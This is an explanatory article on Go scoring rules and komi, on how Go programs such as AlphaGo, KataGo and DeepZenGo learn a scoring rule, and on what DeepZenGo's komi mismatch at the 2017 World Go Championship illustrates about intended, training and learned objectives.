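# Whether AI Systems Trained Under One Set of Rules Can Play by Another, and What This Shows About Specifying Goals

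## The scoring rules of Go and how a program learns to win

Go is a two-player board game, and the East Asian countries where it is most popular count the final score in different ways. The strongest Go programs play far above human level, and each learned the game under a particular scoring rule. If users enter such a program in a game with a different scoring rule, it may play to win under the new rule, under the old one, or in some way that fits neither. Which of these happens matters outside Go too, because anyone who trains an AI system has to worry that the training rewards something slightly different from what people want.

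### Two ways to count a board

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The grid is usually 19 lines by 19, which gives 361 points. Black plays first. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and then removes the group from the board. Empty points that one player has walled off are that player's territory. A player with no useful move left passes, and two passes in a row end play.

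Under area scoring, the Chinese method, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Under territory scoring, the Japanese and Korean method, it is the empty points they surround plus the enemy stones they have captured. If a player puts a needless stone inside their own territory, their area score stays the same because the stone counts as much as the empty point it fills, but under territory scoring they lose a point because the stone counts for nothing. Chen (2011), in *The History of Go Rules*, calls scoring the most fundamental difference among present-day rule sets. Chen, who helped write China's 2002 rules, thinks territory scoring is logically flawed but concedes that most people prefer it because it is simple and practical.

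Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the customary values as 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents draws. These values are estimates, since nobody has derived them, and officials revise them. According to NRICH, a mathematics education site, the Japanese komi rose from 4.5 to 5.5 and then, in 2002, to 6.5. A program may therefore be trained with a komi that later stops being standard.

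When play stops, the board usually still holds some stones that could not avoid capture if the game went on. Players call these dead stones and do not bother to capture them. Under *The Japanese Rules of Go* (1989), from Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, play stops after two passes, but the game ends only once the players agree which stones are dead. Each player then removes the dead enemy stones from their own territory and adds them to their prisoners. Territory scoring needs this agreement because carrying out the captures would lose points. A player who fills two of their own points to take a stone that already counts as a prisoner loses two points if the opponent passes in the meantime. Under area scoring, the same captures lose no points, so players who disagree can play on.

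A computer needs scoring rules that don't depend on the players reaching an agreement. The usual choice is a set of ten short rules by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, in *The game of Go*. Two consecutive passes end the game, and a player's score is the number of points of her colour plus the number of empty points that "reach only her colour", meaning that no path through adjacent empty points leads from them to an enemy stone. The ten rules do not mention dead stones, though a comment lets human players remove them by agreement as a shortcut. A stone that nobody has captured therefore counts as alive. Suppose White has walled off 20 points with one black stone inside that cannot avoid capture. If the stone is removed, White scores 20 there. If it stays, Black scores 1 point for it and the other 19 points, assuming they all connect, reach both colours and score for nobody, which is a difference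 of 21 points, far more than any komi.

*Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023), a collection of fast game simulators for training programs, adopts the Tromp-Taylor rules, which it describes as common in computer Go. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* adds that programmers often use a version that forbids suicide (a move that kills one's own stones), and that this version is close to Chinese rules. This holds provided that the players capture the dead stones before the second pass.

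A middle way is to excuse players from capturing enemy stones in territory that a computer can prove is safe. The published rules of KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, define a group as pass-alive if no series of consecutive enemy moves could capture it, even if its owner passed every time. An enclosed region is pass-alive territory if all the groups of the owner's colour that border it are pass-alive and at most one point in it does not touch such a group, which leaves an invader no room to live. A known algorithm checks both conditions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, by KataGo's author David Wu (2020), describes training the program on modified Tromp-Taylor rules. The training did not require players to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory, and it randomly varied komi and the rules on suicide and on ko (back-and-forth captures that could otherwise repeat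 for ever). Being pass-alive is a much stricter condition than ordinary safety, because a group that any strong player would call safe fails the test if its owner would have to answer an attack to save it.

### One board, two winners

Area and territory counts usually agree about the winner, and a short calculation gives the exceptions. Every stone that a player has placed ends up either safe on the board or lost (captured, or dead at the end). A player's area is the surrounded points plus the safe stones, which is the same as the surrounded points plus all stones placed minus those lost. Subtract White's total from Black's and rearrange, as NRICH does, and what comes out is

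Black's area lead = Black's territory lead + (stones Black placed − stones White placed).

If nobody passes before the end, the bracket is 1 when Black makes the last move and 0 when White does. NRICH works through a 7×7 game in which Black placed 20 stones and White placed 19. White won by 3 points under area scoring (26 to 23) and by 4 points under territory scoring (15 to 11).

On a full board the extra stone can decide the game. Suppose that Black makes the first and last moves, placing 121 stones to White's 120, and that the board comes out like this:

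| | Stones placed | Stones lost | Safe stones | Surrounded points | Area count | Territory count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 121 | 10 | 111 | 73 | 184 | 73 + 8 = 81 |
| White | 120 | 8 | 112 | 65 | 177 | 65 + 10 = 75 |

In the same final position, Black leads by 7 points of area and by 6 points of territory. With komi at 6.5, Black wins by half a point under area scoring (184 to 183.5) and loses by half a point under territory scoring (81 to 81.5).

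The example uses the same komi for both counting methods, but real rule sets use different ones. At the customary Chinese komi of 7.5, White also wins this game by area, so Chinese and Japanese officials would agree on the result. They would disagree if White made the last move and Black led by exactly 7. The two methods would then give the same lead, which is enough to win against the Japanese komi of 6.5 but not the Chinese komi of 7.5. The area lead is always odd when every point belongs to a player, because the two areas add up to 361, though a seki (a local standoff) can leave neutral points. An experiment that switches between Chinese and Japanese rules changes both the counting method and the komi, and the effects of these changes can cancel.

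The American Go Association's rules are designed to make area and territory scoring agree. The British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules* explains that a player who passes hands the opponent a stone and White must move last, so both sides use the same number of stones and the two counts match.

### How a count becomes a trained program

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, set the pattern for later programs. Wu and colleagues summarise how DeepMind built it. The developers first trained a policy network, which proposes moves likely to be good, on 28.4 million positions and moves from human games until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by self-play, in batches of 128 games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, the training algorithm made moves from won games more probable and moves from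 lost games less probable. Without search, the improved network won 85% of its games against the open-source program Pachi, compared with 11% for the version trained only on human games.

The developers then trained a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. They had the improved policy network generate 30 million positions by playing itself, and the value network learned to predict who won.

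During play, the program uses its networks together in a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the end and scored.

KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. It has a single network with a policy output and a value output, and David Wu gives its search rule exactly. At each branch of the tree the program follows the move *c* with the highest value of

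V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated result over the continuations of *c* examined so far, P(c) is the probability the policy output gives *c*, N(c) is the number of times the search has visited *c*, and N is the total number of visits to all the candidate moves. The search explores moves the policy favours early. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks, and whether the search keeps choosing that move depends increasingly on V(c).

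When a self-play game ends, a scoring routine (ordinary program code) counts the board, applies komi and returns a win or a loss. Training then adjusts the policy output towards the moves that the search visited most, and the value output towards the recorded result. The penalty on the value output is −1.5 times the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual result, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point, using targets from the same final count. Its main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games.

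A Go network learns the scoring rule only from the win-or-loss labels of millions of games, but it can pick up fine detail from them. The clearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a value network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They labelled each self-play game as a win for Black at every komi below Black's final lead and a loss at every komi above it, so a game that Black finished 7 points ahead was a win at 6.5 and a loss at 7.5. For one position in the paper, the network estimated Black's chances at 42.4% for komi of 5.5 and 6.5, 34.0% for 7.5 and 33.9% for 8.5. The estimate drops between 6.5 and 7.5 and is nearly flat on either side, as it should be if an area lead is always odd, and the network learned this pattern from the labels alone.

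### Where a rule can sit

A scoring rule can therefore be in several parts of a program, some much easier to change than others.

A programmer can easily change komi in the scoring routine by editing a number, but the edit doesn't affect a network already trained on the old routine's results. To change what the network has learned, the developers have to produce new training labels and train again, which Wu and colleagues describe as costly. Even relabelling old games takes some foresight, because a game that stops as soon as one side has clearly won has no exact final lead. Wu and colleagues therefore played all 30 million of their self-play games until every point had an owner.

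The scoring rule can also appear in the network's inputs, though in many programs it does not. Koyamada and colleagues copy the input format of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor: sixteen grids for the stones in the last eight positions, plus one for the colour of the player to move. They explain that the last grid lets the program take komi into account. This works only because komi in their simulator is 6.5 by default, so the colour grid is enough to show whether the player to move gets the 6.5 points. Such a network has no input through which a user could change komi to 7.5. KataGo's network, by contrast, receives komi and some of the other rules as inputs.

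Finally, when a search line reaches a position where both sides have passed, the program can run the scoring routine on the board instead of estimating the result. AlphaGo used the routine much earlier, because it played every rollout to the end of the game.

A rule change can therefore affect one part of a program but not another. If an operator sets komi to 6.5 after training at 7.5, the search scores finished games at 6.5, while the value network still evaluates unfinished positions as if komi were 7.5. In the opening, a program without rollouts reaches almost no finished games in its search, so it plays almost entirely by the old komi. In the last few moves the new komi may take over, perhaps too late to affect the result. Games decided by a single point of komi are rare, but the program DeepZenGo lost one to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting.

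### Intended, training and learned objectives

People tend to use the word "goal" for three different things, and distinguishing them helps explain what has gone wrong in such a game.

The intended objective is what the people using the system want it to achieve. If a club enters a program in a Japanese tournament, the intended objective is to win under territory scoring with a komi of 6.5.

The training objective is what the training process actually rewards. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning self-play games at komi 7.5, and a half-point win counted as much as a large one. The club's wishes did not affect this objective, which the developers could find in their own code.

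The learned objective is the one that best describes what the trained system does, including in new situations. No line of code contains it, so people have to infer it from behaviour. Suppose the club's program is playing White and can finish the game in two ways. One almost certainly leaves Black ahead by 7 points before komi, while the other is a little riskier and leaves Black ahead by 5. Both endings win for White at komi 7.5, so the safer one is better, but it loses at komi 6.5. If the program keeps choosing it at 6.5, then "win at komi 7.5" describes the program better than "win under the rules in force" does. A single such choice would be weak evidence, since the program may have miscounted.

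No amount of self-play at komi 7.5 could have shown which description is correct, because the two predict the same moves as long as the komi stays the same. Telling them apart requires changing a rule. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

A proxy objective agrees with the intended one in most cases seen so far but not in all. "Win by area at komi 7.5" is a very good proxy for "win by territory at komi 6.5". In a game without seki or early passes, the arithmetic above shows that the winner differs only when White moves last and Black leads by exactly 7. This is a large part of why people can run a program under rules it never trained on without much trouble.

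Some proxies are deliberate, such as the one KataGo's developers wrote for self-play under Japanese rules. Those rules depend on players agreeing about which stones are dead, so the developers needed a mechanical substitute. It adds two phases of play after the normal game, and in the second, each move earns a point of compensation, so a program can capture dead stones without lowering its score. According to the KataGo rules page, the substitute does not match Japanese rules perfectly. In a rare position known as "three points without capturing", it usually awards three points, as Japanese tradition did, while the Nihon Ki-in rules of 1989 treat the position as a seki, which contains no territory. A program that had completely mastered the substitute could leave that position alone to keep the three points, and lose the game if it were scored under the 1989 rules.

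## What happens when a program trained on one komi plays under another

A value network trained at komi 7.5 estimates the chance that Black will finish more than 7.5 points ahead on the board. It still estimates this when the program plays at komi 6.5, where any lead above 6.5 wins for Black, so its estimates are biased towards White. The bias is slight for most of a game, but in the last moves the network can put Black's chance of winning near zero when Black is certain to win.

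Figures from Wu and colleagues illustrate how it grows. On an empty board, their network with 41 komi outputs estimated Black's chances of winning at about 50% for komi 7.5 and 63% for komi 0.5, a difference of just under 2 percentage points per point of komi on average. In the position from the previous section, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 lowered Black's estimated chances by 8 percentage points. When a game is almost over and both players can count the result, the same increase can take Black's chances from near 100% to near 0%.

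A program can tolerate a bias that is the same for every move, because it only has to rank its moves. If all of Black's options look 8 percentage points worse than they are, the best one still comes first. The ranking gets worse when the bias is large for some moves and absent for others, which happens when Black's lead is close to 7.

Suppose Black is to move near the end of a game at komi 6.5. The best moves keep a lead of 7 points before komi and win, while the others reduce it to 5 or less and lose. At komi 7.5 all of them lose, so a network trained at 7.5 gives every move a near-zero chance of winning and doesn't separate the good moves from the bad ones. The same problem arises for White, as in the club's game in the previous section. The network rates both holding Black to a lead of 5 and allowing a lead of 7 as near-certain wins for White.

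The network distinguishes a Black lead of 7 from a lead of 9, although Black wins with either at komi 6.5. If the program has Black and leads by 7, it therefore evaluates a won game as lost and may take risks to gain two points it does not need. If it has White and trails by 7 before komi, it evaluates a lost game as won and plays safe moves when it should be looking for two more points.

Programs with rollouts had a partial remedy. An operator can score the rollouts at komi 6.5 without any retraining, and both AlphaGo and CGI, the program that Wu and colleagues built, gave them half the weight in each evaluation. The numbers in this example are invented:

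| Black's move leads to | Value network (komi 7.5) | Rollouts (komi 6.5) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a lead of 7 | 2% | 70% | 36% |
| a lead of 5 | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| a lead of 3 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

The value network barely helps compare the moves, but the rollouts still rank the right one first. Wu and colleagues think this is why most programs of the time could manage with networks trained at a komi of 7.5. This method works only if the rollouts play the endgame accurately, and later programs that dropped rollouts, such as AlphaGo Zero, can't use it.

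### Why 5.5 and 6.5 are almost the same game

A difference of one point in komi sounds like the smallest possible change, but under area scoring its effect depends on which point it is. Black's lead is odd when every one of the 361 points belongs to a player, as the previous section explained, and a point that changes hands moves it by two. The winners at three values of komi are then as follows:

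| Black's area lead | Komi 5.5 | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | White | White | White |
| 6 (rare) | Black | White | White |
| 7 | Black | Black | White |
| 9 | Black | Black | Black |

Komi of 5.5 and 6.5 produce different winners only when Black finishes 6 points ahead, which requires an odd number of neutral points, meaning points that belong to neither player. Some sekis leave neutral points because neither player can fill the shared empty points without losing their own group. Wu and colleagues found that 1.5% of their self-play games ended with an odd number of neutral points. In the other 98.5%, komi of 5.5 and 6.5 must give the same winner. Raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5, however, changes the winner of every game that Black finishes 7 points ahead.

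This argument depends on the number of points being odd, so small boards provide a check on it. The forum thread *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size* lists the probable komi for perfect play under Chinese rules as 9 on a 3×3 board, 25 on a 5×5 board, 2 on a 4×4 board and 4 on a 6×6 board. In each case, the komi is odd or even to match the number of points on the board. The Japanese values in the same list (8, 24, 0 and 3) do not follow this pattern. KataGo's author, posting in the thread as lightvector, remarks that on the full-sized board odd komi are the ones that matter under Chinese rules if there is no seki.

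Sekis are rare, but a player can sometimes choose whether to make one. *A mysterious corner*, another forum thread, describes a corner with two main lines of play, one of which ends in a seki. The poster found that KataGo's evaluation changed with the rule set and with whether the komi was odd or even.

Because leads under territory scoring can be odd or even, no half-point komi in area training exactly matches the Japanese komi of 6.5. By the formula in the previous section, an area lead of 7 for Black is a territory lead of 6 if Black moved last and 7 if White did. At komi 6.5, Black loses the first game and wins the second. A network trained by area at komi 7.5 treats both as losses for Black, and one trained by area at 6.5 treats both as wins, so each is wrong about one game. Bill Spight, a Go player, suggested in the forum thread *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* (2017)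 training by area at a komi of exactly 7. An area lead of 7 would then be a tie, which is reasonable because Black would win about half of such games under the Japanese count. He thought adding a "button" worth half a point, which a player could take instead of moving, would be even better. If Black filled the last neutral point to lead by 7, White would take the button and win. If White filled it, Black would take the button and win. Both results would match the Japanese count.

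### DeepZenGo at the World Go Championship

Spight was writing about DeepZenGo, which had just lost at the World Go Championship, held by the Nihon Ki-in in Osaka in March 2017. The other players were one professional each from Korea, China and Japan. DeepZenGo, developed by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, was among the strongest programs of the time. A few days earlier, it had come second among 29 programs in a computer tournament in Tokyo, according to *The Power Report* (Power, 2017). The championship used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5.

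DeepZenGo played White against Mi Yuting of China on the first day of the 2017 World Go Championship and lost by resignation after 283 moves (results page, *World Go Championship 2017*). In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, Morawiecki (2017) reported that at one point in the endgame the program estimated its chance of winning at 84%, although it was already clearly two or three points behind.

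Kato replied within two hours that the team had trained the value network under Chinese rules at komi 7.5, and that using it under Japanese rules at 6.5 would cause some error in close games. The developers knew this before the tournament, but they thought such games would be very rare and put off a correction that Kato called "not so easy". Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, explained on the list that the hard part was getting games to train a network on for each value of komi. The training itself meant letting a computer run in the background for two to four weeks, which he considered easy.

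Leaving the problem alone was a reasonable risk, because the point rarely matters. DeepMind had not needed to take that risk, because AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol both used Chinese rules, as Ingo Althöfer pointed out in the same thread.

The record does not clearly support Wu and colleagues, who cite the loss to Mi as a real game in which the difference between komi 6.5 and 7.5 changed the outcome. The game ended in resignation, so nobody counted a final score. If the onlookers were right that White was 2.5 points behind at komi 6.5, Black led by 9 on the board, which also wins at komi 7.5. In that case, an accurate network trained at 7.5 would have rated the position as lost for White, so the wrong komi alone cannot have produced the 84%.

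But value networks in 2017 were often inaccurate by a couple of points. Wu and colleagues compared the lead their network predicted in human games with the final lead. Even near the end, the prediction was exactly right only 32% of the time and within three points about 75% of the time, though late mistakes by the players account for some of the misses. If DeepZenGo's network misjudged Black's lead as 7 when it was really 9, it would have rated the position as won for White at komi 7.5. A network trained at 6.5 that made the same error would still have rated the position as lost for White. An ordinary two-point error combined with the wrong komi therefore explains the estimate better than either does alone. This explanation remains a guess, because Kato's reply pointed to a known weakness but gave no analysis of the game.

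DeepZenGo played White again the next day, against Park Junghwan of Korea. It had been winning, but it gave away points in the endgame and resigned after 347 moves. Morawiecki suspected the same komi problem as the day before. Kato disagreed. The team had set komi to 5.5 for this game, a correction explained in the next section, and he thought it had worked.

Kato himself blamed a misread local position. The program had evaluated three black stones near the upper left as dead, but White could not capture them. When the search found this, the program played several bad moves inside White's own territory. Kato attributed these to the horizon effect, in which a search that looks only a limited distance ahead chooses moves that postpone a loss beyond that distance without preventing it. The value network then judged a group of white stones alive in a seki because the shape resembled one. The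 rollouts did not correct the mistake because capturing the group took many moves.

Kato also gave the program two minutes on the position where the strange play had begun, at move 234, and it always chose a more normal-looking move than the one it had made in the game. The real game had a longer time limit and a much larger search tree. Kato wrote that one possible interpretation was that the deeper search had reached the false seki and the program had steered towards it as a sure win. A program that wrongly evaluates a group as alive can lose at any komi, so if Kato was right, the rules had little to do with this loss.

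On the last day DeepZenGo, playing Black under the same rules, beat Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player. A poster in *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* relayed the professional Michael Redmond's comment that the program had been about ten points ahead towards the end, far too many for a point of komi to matter. Three days later, Power reports, it also beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo in an even game, so it was still playing at a professional level even if the mismatch had weakened it.

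Japanese organisers had no reason to change their rules for DeepZenGo. When it played Mi and Park again in a later series, the sponsor Dwango's match rules, *囲碁電王戦 FINAL 対局ルール*, again specified Japanese rules with komi 6.5. They also allowed the operators only to enter the opponent's moves and deal with faults during play, so any correction had to be in place before the game began.

Players on Go forums reported further cases, but these are anecdotes. According to posts in the *DeepZenGo thread*, the program lost a game by half a point on the Go server Tygem in October 2017, and one poster counted the same game as a win for it under Chinese rules. The poster argued that DeepZenGo normally resigned when it was losing, but here it had played on until the score was counted. The game contained a seki, which the two rule sets score differently, so komi was at most part of the cause. Another poster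 suspected a bug, because a new version of the program had appeared a few hours before. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* a poster recalled that the program had failed several times in close games under Japanese rules, but the poster gave no game records and may partly have been remembering the championship.

### How often the missing point decides a game

Wu and colleagues used records of human games from the KGS server to measure the size of the problem. The relevant games are those that Black won by half a point at komi 6.5, since White would have won them at 7.5. The paper gives their share as 0.78% in one passage and 0.68% in another, without explaining the difference. The first figure appears in the analysis of a set of 10,000 games, while the second corresponds to 2,630 games out of roughly 387,000. If the 10,000 games are the basis of the first figure, chance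 alone would shift it by about 0.1 percentage points, so the two are compatible. Either way, the extra point of komi would change the winner in about one game in 130 to 150. If the totals include games that ended in resignation, as the paper's wording suggests, the share among games that players counted is higher.

The share of games with the wrong winner grows with the gap in komi. In handicap games the weaker player takes Black and komi is usually 0.5. A network trained at 7.5 then gets the winner wrong in every game that Black wins by 0.5 to 6.5 points, and Wu and colleagues put these at 5.33% of games played at komi 0.5. That is about 0.76% for each of the seven margins, close to the share they found for the single margin between 6.5 and 7.5.

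Users of analysis programs encountered this larger gap when they reviewed games with Leela Zero, an open-source program that always assumes a komi of 7.5. A poster in *Include warning on LeelaZero analysis when not 7.5 komi* asked an online Go server to warn people when a game used a different komi. The poster wrote that the analysis of a game at komi 0.5 was invalid and differed greatly from KataGo's, but that it would be only slightly wrong for Japanese games at 6.5.

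In the games at komi 0.5, an evaluation that stopped at the opening would have favoured the network trained for the wrong objective. Wu and colleagues compared the prediction errors of two networks on these games, one trained only at komi 7.5 and the other read at its output for komi 0.5. In the opening, the komi 7.5 network had an average error of about 0.5, against 0.6 for the other. This was because White was often the stronger player, and Black won only 39.88% of the games. The komi 0.5 output gave Black a 63% chance at the start, as it should for equal players, while the komi 7.5 network gave about 50%, which happened to be closer to Black's actual win rate. The komi 0.5 output had the smaller error only after about move 150, because by then the position on the board predicted the result better than the players' ranks did.

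To test how much the wrong komi weakens play, Wu and colleagues took the 2,630 games at komi 6.5 that Black had won by half a point. They went back ten moves from the end of each game and had two versions of their program finish it at komi 6.5, one using the network's output for 6.5 and the other its output for 7.5. The two versions played each position twice, swapping colours, with one second per move.

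The version with the right komi won 51.52% of these games, plus or minus 1.22. If the margin is a 95% interval, as it is for the paper's other win rates, it just excludes an even score. Swapping colours cancels any advantage in the starting position, so the overall result depends on how often each version won from both sides. The version with the right komi won from both sides in 80 more positions than the other version, which is 3% of the 2,630.

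This effect is small even among games chosen because the missing point could decide them. These are about 0.7% of all games at komi 6.5, so over all games the effect is roughly one extra win in 10,000. Wu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the rollouts still scored games at the right komi. The second is that the human players had often made mistakes in their last ten moves, so many of the positions would not have ended with Black 7 points ahead under good play, and in those the two outputs may well have agreed.

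The experiment probably understates how much the wrong komi would weaken a program like DeepZenGo. Both versions used outputs of the same network, which had been trained on labels at 41 values of komi. Wu and colleagues had found that training on many komi at once improves a network even at 7.5. A program with such a network beat one with an ordinary value network in 60.4% of 500 games. So the version with the wrong komi evaluated positions better than a network trained only on results at 7.5. The experiment did not test an ordinary 7.5 network on these positions.

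Starting ten moves from the end is a more serious limitation. A program that misjudges a lead of 7 does so throughout the endgame, which can last a hundred moves or more, and it could pass up two points on any of those moves. By the last ten moves, few points are left to win or lose, and the rollouts are short and fairly reliable. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the changed komi where the program has the fewest chances to make a mistake and the rollouts help it most. A comparison over full games, with separately trained networks and no rollouts, could find a larger effect.

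### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Even a much larger effect would hardly show in a program's average strength. If the wrong komi made a program lose every game that the missing point decides, its win rate at komi 6.5 would fall by less than one percentage point. A developer would need about 20,000 games to measure a win rate to within 0.7 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' comparisons between networks used 500 games each and had margins of error of about 4.3 points, which was precise enough for their purpose but too imprecise to reveal this problem. They could detect it with 2,630 games only because they had picked out the games where the two values of komi produce different winners.

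The errors occur mostly in those games because in nearly all others the same side wins under both komi values. A program that plays to win at komi 7.5 also plays well at 6.5, except in close endgames. Its developers can find this weakness in advance by working out which final scores the two rules treat differently and testing games that end with those scores. For komi, working out the scores takes one line of arithmetic. DeepZenGo's developers had identified the problem before the championship, but they had no easy correction and no reason to expect the case to come up in one of three games.

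They may also have underestimated how often it would come up, if they based their estimate on ordinary games. In human games both players know the komi, and Black finishes exactly 7 ahead about as often as at any nearby margin. A program with a different komi in its value network can make this result more common. In the thread about the loss to Mi, Althöfer described experiments he had run years earlier with simulation-based search in games where each side had its own winning condition, so both could win by their own rules. He wrote that this happened "rather often" but gave no figures. In his Go example, Black plays as if komi were 5.5 and White as if it were 7.5. Black is satisfied with a lead of 6 or more, and White is satisfied if Black leads by 7 or less, so neither has a reason to change a lead of 6 or 7.

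DeepZenGo was in a similar position when it played White at komi 6.5. Its value network rated a black lead of 7 as a win for White, while a human opponent who could count knew it was a win for Black, so both would play safe moves to keep the lead at 7. If the program played Black, it would try to raise the lead from 7 to 9 while its opponent tried to reduce it to 5, and a final lead of exactly 7 should be less common. How often the two objectives give different winners therefore depends on the players as well as the rules, and a count from human games, such as the 0.7%, may be too low for a program playing White.

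## Three ways to tell a program which rules apply

DeepZenGo's developers knew that their value network evaluated positions using the wrong komi, but they had no easy way to correct it. Developers can put the right rule in any of three places: the scoring code that the search runs, the network's outputs, or its inputs. Editing the scoring code takes minutes, but it affects only the lines of play that the search follows to the end of the game. Changing the outputs or the inputs means training a new network, which can apply the rule from the first move.

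### Changing the scoring code

An operator can score rollouts at a new komi without retraining the program. As the previous section showed, this can be enough to find the winning move even when the value network rates every move as losing, because AlphaGo and CGI gave rollouts half the weight in each evaluation.

Before the game against Park, DeepZenGo's team set komi to 5.5 in the rollouts, while the network still assumed 7.5. The team hoped that the two errors would cancel and make the program play as if komi were 6.5. In the mailing-list thread that Morawiecki started, Kato wrote only that the team had set komi to 5.5. Wu and colleagues, who cite another message of his, explain that this was the komi of the rollouts.

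While the result is still open, the errors nearly cancel. Suppose Black's final lead is normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10. Black then leads by more than 5.5 points in 67.4% of games and by more than 7.5 in 59.9%. The average of the two is 63.6%, close to the true 63.7% chance of winning at komi 6.5.

At the end of the game the chances no longer change smoothly with komi. If the network and the rollouts both evaluate the position exactly, each for its own komi, Black's chances come out like this:

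| Black's lead | Result at komi 6.5 | Network at 7.5 | Rollouts at 5.5 | Average | Average if rollouts use 6.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | loss | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 7 | win | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 8 | win | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the correction, leads of 6 and 7 get the same value, although at the real komi of 6.5 Black loses with a lead of 6 and wins with a lead of 7. Rollouts at 6.5 would have given them different values. The correction removes a bias from the opening and middle game but can make the program miss the winning move in the last few moves of a very close game. A program could avoid this by switching the rollouts back to 6.5 for the endgame.

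How much this mattered for DeepZenGo depends on how its rollouts counted the board, which neither Kato nor Wu and colleagues explain. If they counted territory, leads of 6 are common, so the problem does occur. If they counted area, leads are almost always odd, so rollouts at 5.5 and 6.5 give nearly the same results and the correction changes little. An area lead of 7 then gets a value of ½ either way, which is about right for Japanese rules and matches Spight's suggestion of training at an area komi of exactly 7.

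CGI's rollouts give another reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues compared estimates for the empty board at different values of komi and found that the rollouts' estimates changed less with komi than the network's did. If DeepZenGo's rollouts were similar, lowering their komi by one point corrected only part of the network's error. Kato thought the correction had worked, but a single game is too little evidence to tell.

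Programs without rollouts cannot use this correction. Cazenave's Golois is one such program. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* includes its search routine, which runs the scoring code only when a line of play reaches the end of the game.

The scoring code can depend on the program's judgement. According to the release notes for KataGo 1.8.1, the program reports the mechanical count after two passes under Tromp-Taylor rules. Under other rules, it reports an estimated score with the dead stones removed, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the program identifies dead stones.

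### Why a planner can change its goal

A planner needs a model, which gives the position that follows each move, and an objective, which gives the value of a finished position. If these are separate pieces of code and the planner can search every line of play to the end, replacing the objective is enough for the same search to find the best moves for a new goal, even one the model's programmer never considered.

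A computer can do this for Go on a 3×3 board. For the full board, Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^360 for the game tree's complexity, so the search has to stop early and rely on a value network. If the network outputs only a chance of winning, that estimate applies to the old objective, and nobody can calculate the chance at another komi from it.

A network that predicts the final score is easier to reuse, because code can apply an objective to the prediction afterwards. KataGo partly works this way. Its search adds a bonus for larger leads (see the next section), which an ordinary formula computes from the network's predicted score. Two days into the main training run, David Wu reduced the bonus's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 by changing one number.

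MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its model of the game instead of using one that programmers had written. Its network predicts rewards, values and good moves from internal lists of numbers, and the search looks ahead by updating these numbers without building the future board. Even when a line of play runs past the end of the game, the search uses the network's predicted value instead of counting the score. This allowed MuZero to learn Atari games as well as Go without a programmed model of their rules, but it left the search with no scoring routine to edit. If an operator changed the komi, this would change the rewards in future training games but would not affect the current search.

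### One output for each komi

CGI's value network has the 41 komi outputs described in the first section, and each finished game provides a label for all of them. To play at komi 6.5, the program reads the output for 6.5.

The outputs share every layer of the network except the last, so they all use the same analysis of the position. This saves a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues needed about two weeks to train one network on a machine with four graphics cards. Training forty-one separate networks on the same machine would have taken about a year and a half, even if they had all reused the same games.

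Code can also combine the outputs to handle a komi that is not among them. The chance that Black wins at komi 6.5 minus the chance at 7.5 is the chance that Black leads by exactly 7 points. In the position from the first section, this is 42.4% − 34.0%, or 8.4%, while the chance of a lead of exactly 6 is only 0.03%, because even leads are rare. The network never trained on whole-number komi, but its outputs give Black a 34.0% chance of winning at komi 7, an 8.4% chance of tying and a 57.6% chance of losing. Code can use the same figures to calculate the chance of meeting other objectives, such as winning by at least 10 points, if they depend only on the lead and the 41 outputs cover the range.

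Cazenave independently developed the same approach for Golois, which has nine outputs. Each output corresponds to a whole-number threshold for Black's area count, starting at 180. Area leads normally change in steps of two, so one output covers both komi values in a pair such as 5.5 and 6.5. The design was useful on the KGS server, where Golois reached 8 dan, a high amateur rank, and mostly played handicap games with a komi of 0.5.

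The network with 41 tasks was stronger at the original task than a single-output network, although one might expect the extra tasks to weaken it. As the previous section mentioned, it won 60.4% of games against the single-output network. When Wu and colleagues also trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, it won 67.6%.

Most of this improvement probably comes from the extra detail in the labels, not from komi. A network that predicted ownership but had only one komi output was about as strong as the 41-output network, which won 49.2% of the games between the two. The published table lists the ownership network's win rate against the plain one as 66.6%, but lists the plain network's win rate in the same match as 39.4%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be right. The margin of error printed beside 66.6% fits 60.6% better, which would also agree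 with the 39.4%.

KataGo provides separate evidence that detailed labels help. In a shorter training run, David Wu trained a network without the ownership and score predictions, and it was 190 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the stronger side wins about three games in four. He explains that with only a win or loss, the network has to infer which part of the board decided the game, while ownership labels identify the area it predicted incorrectly.

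### Why rescoring old games is not quite enough

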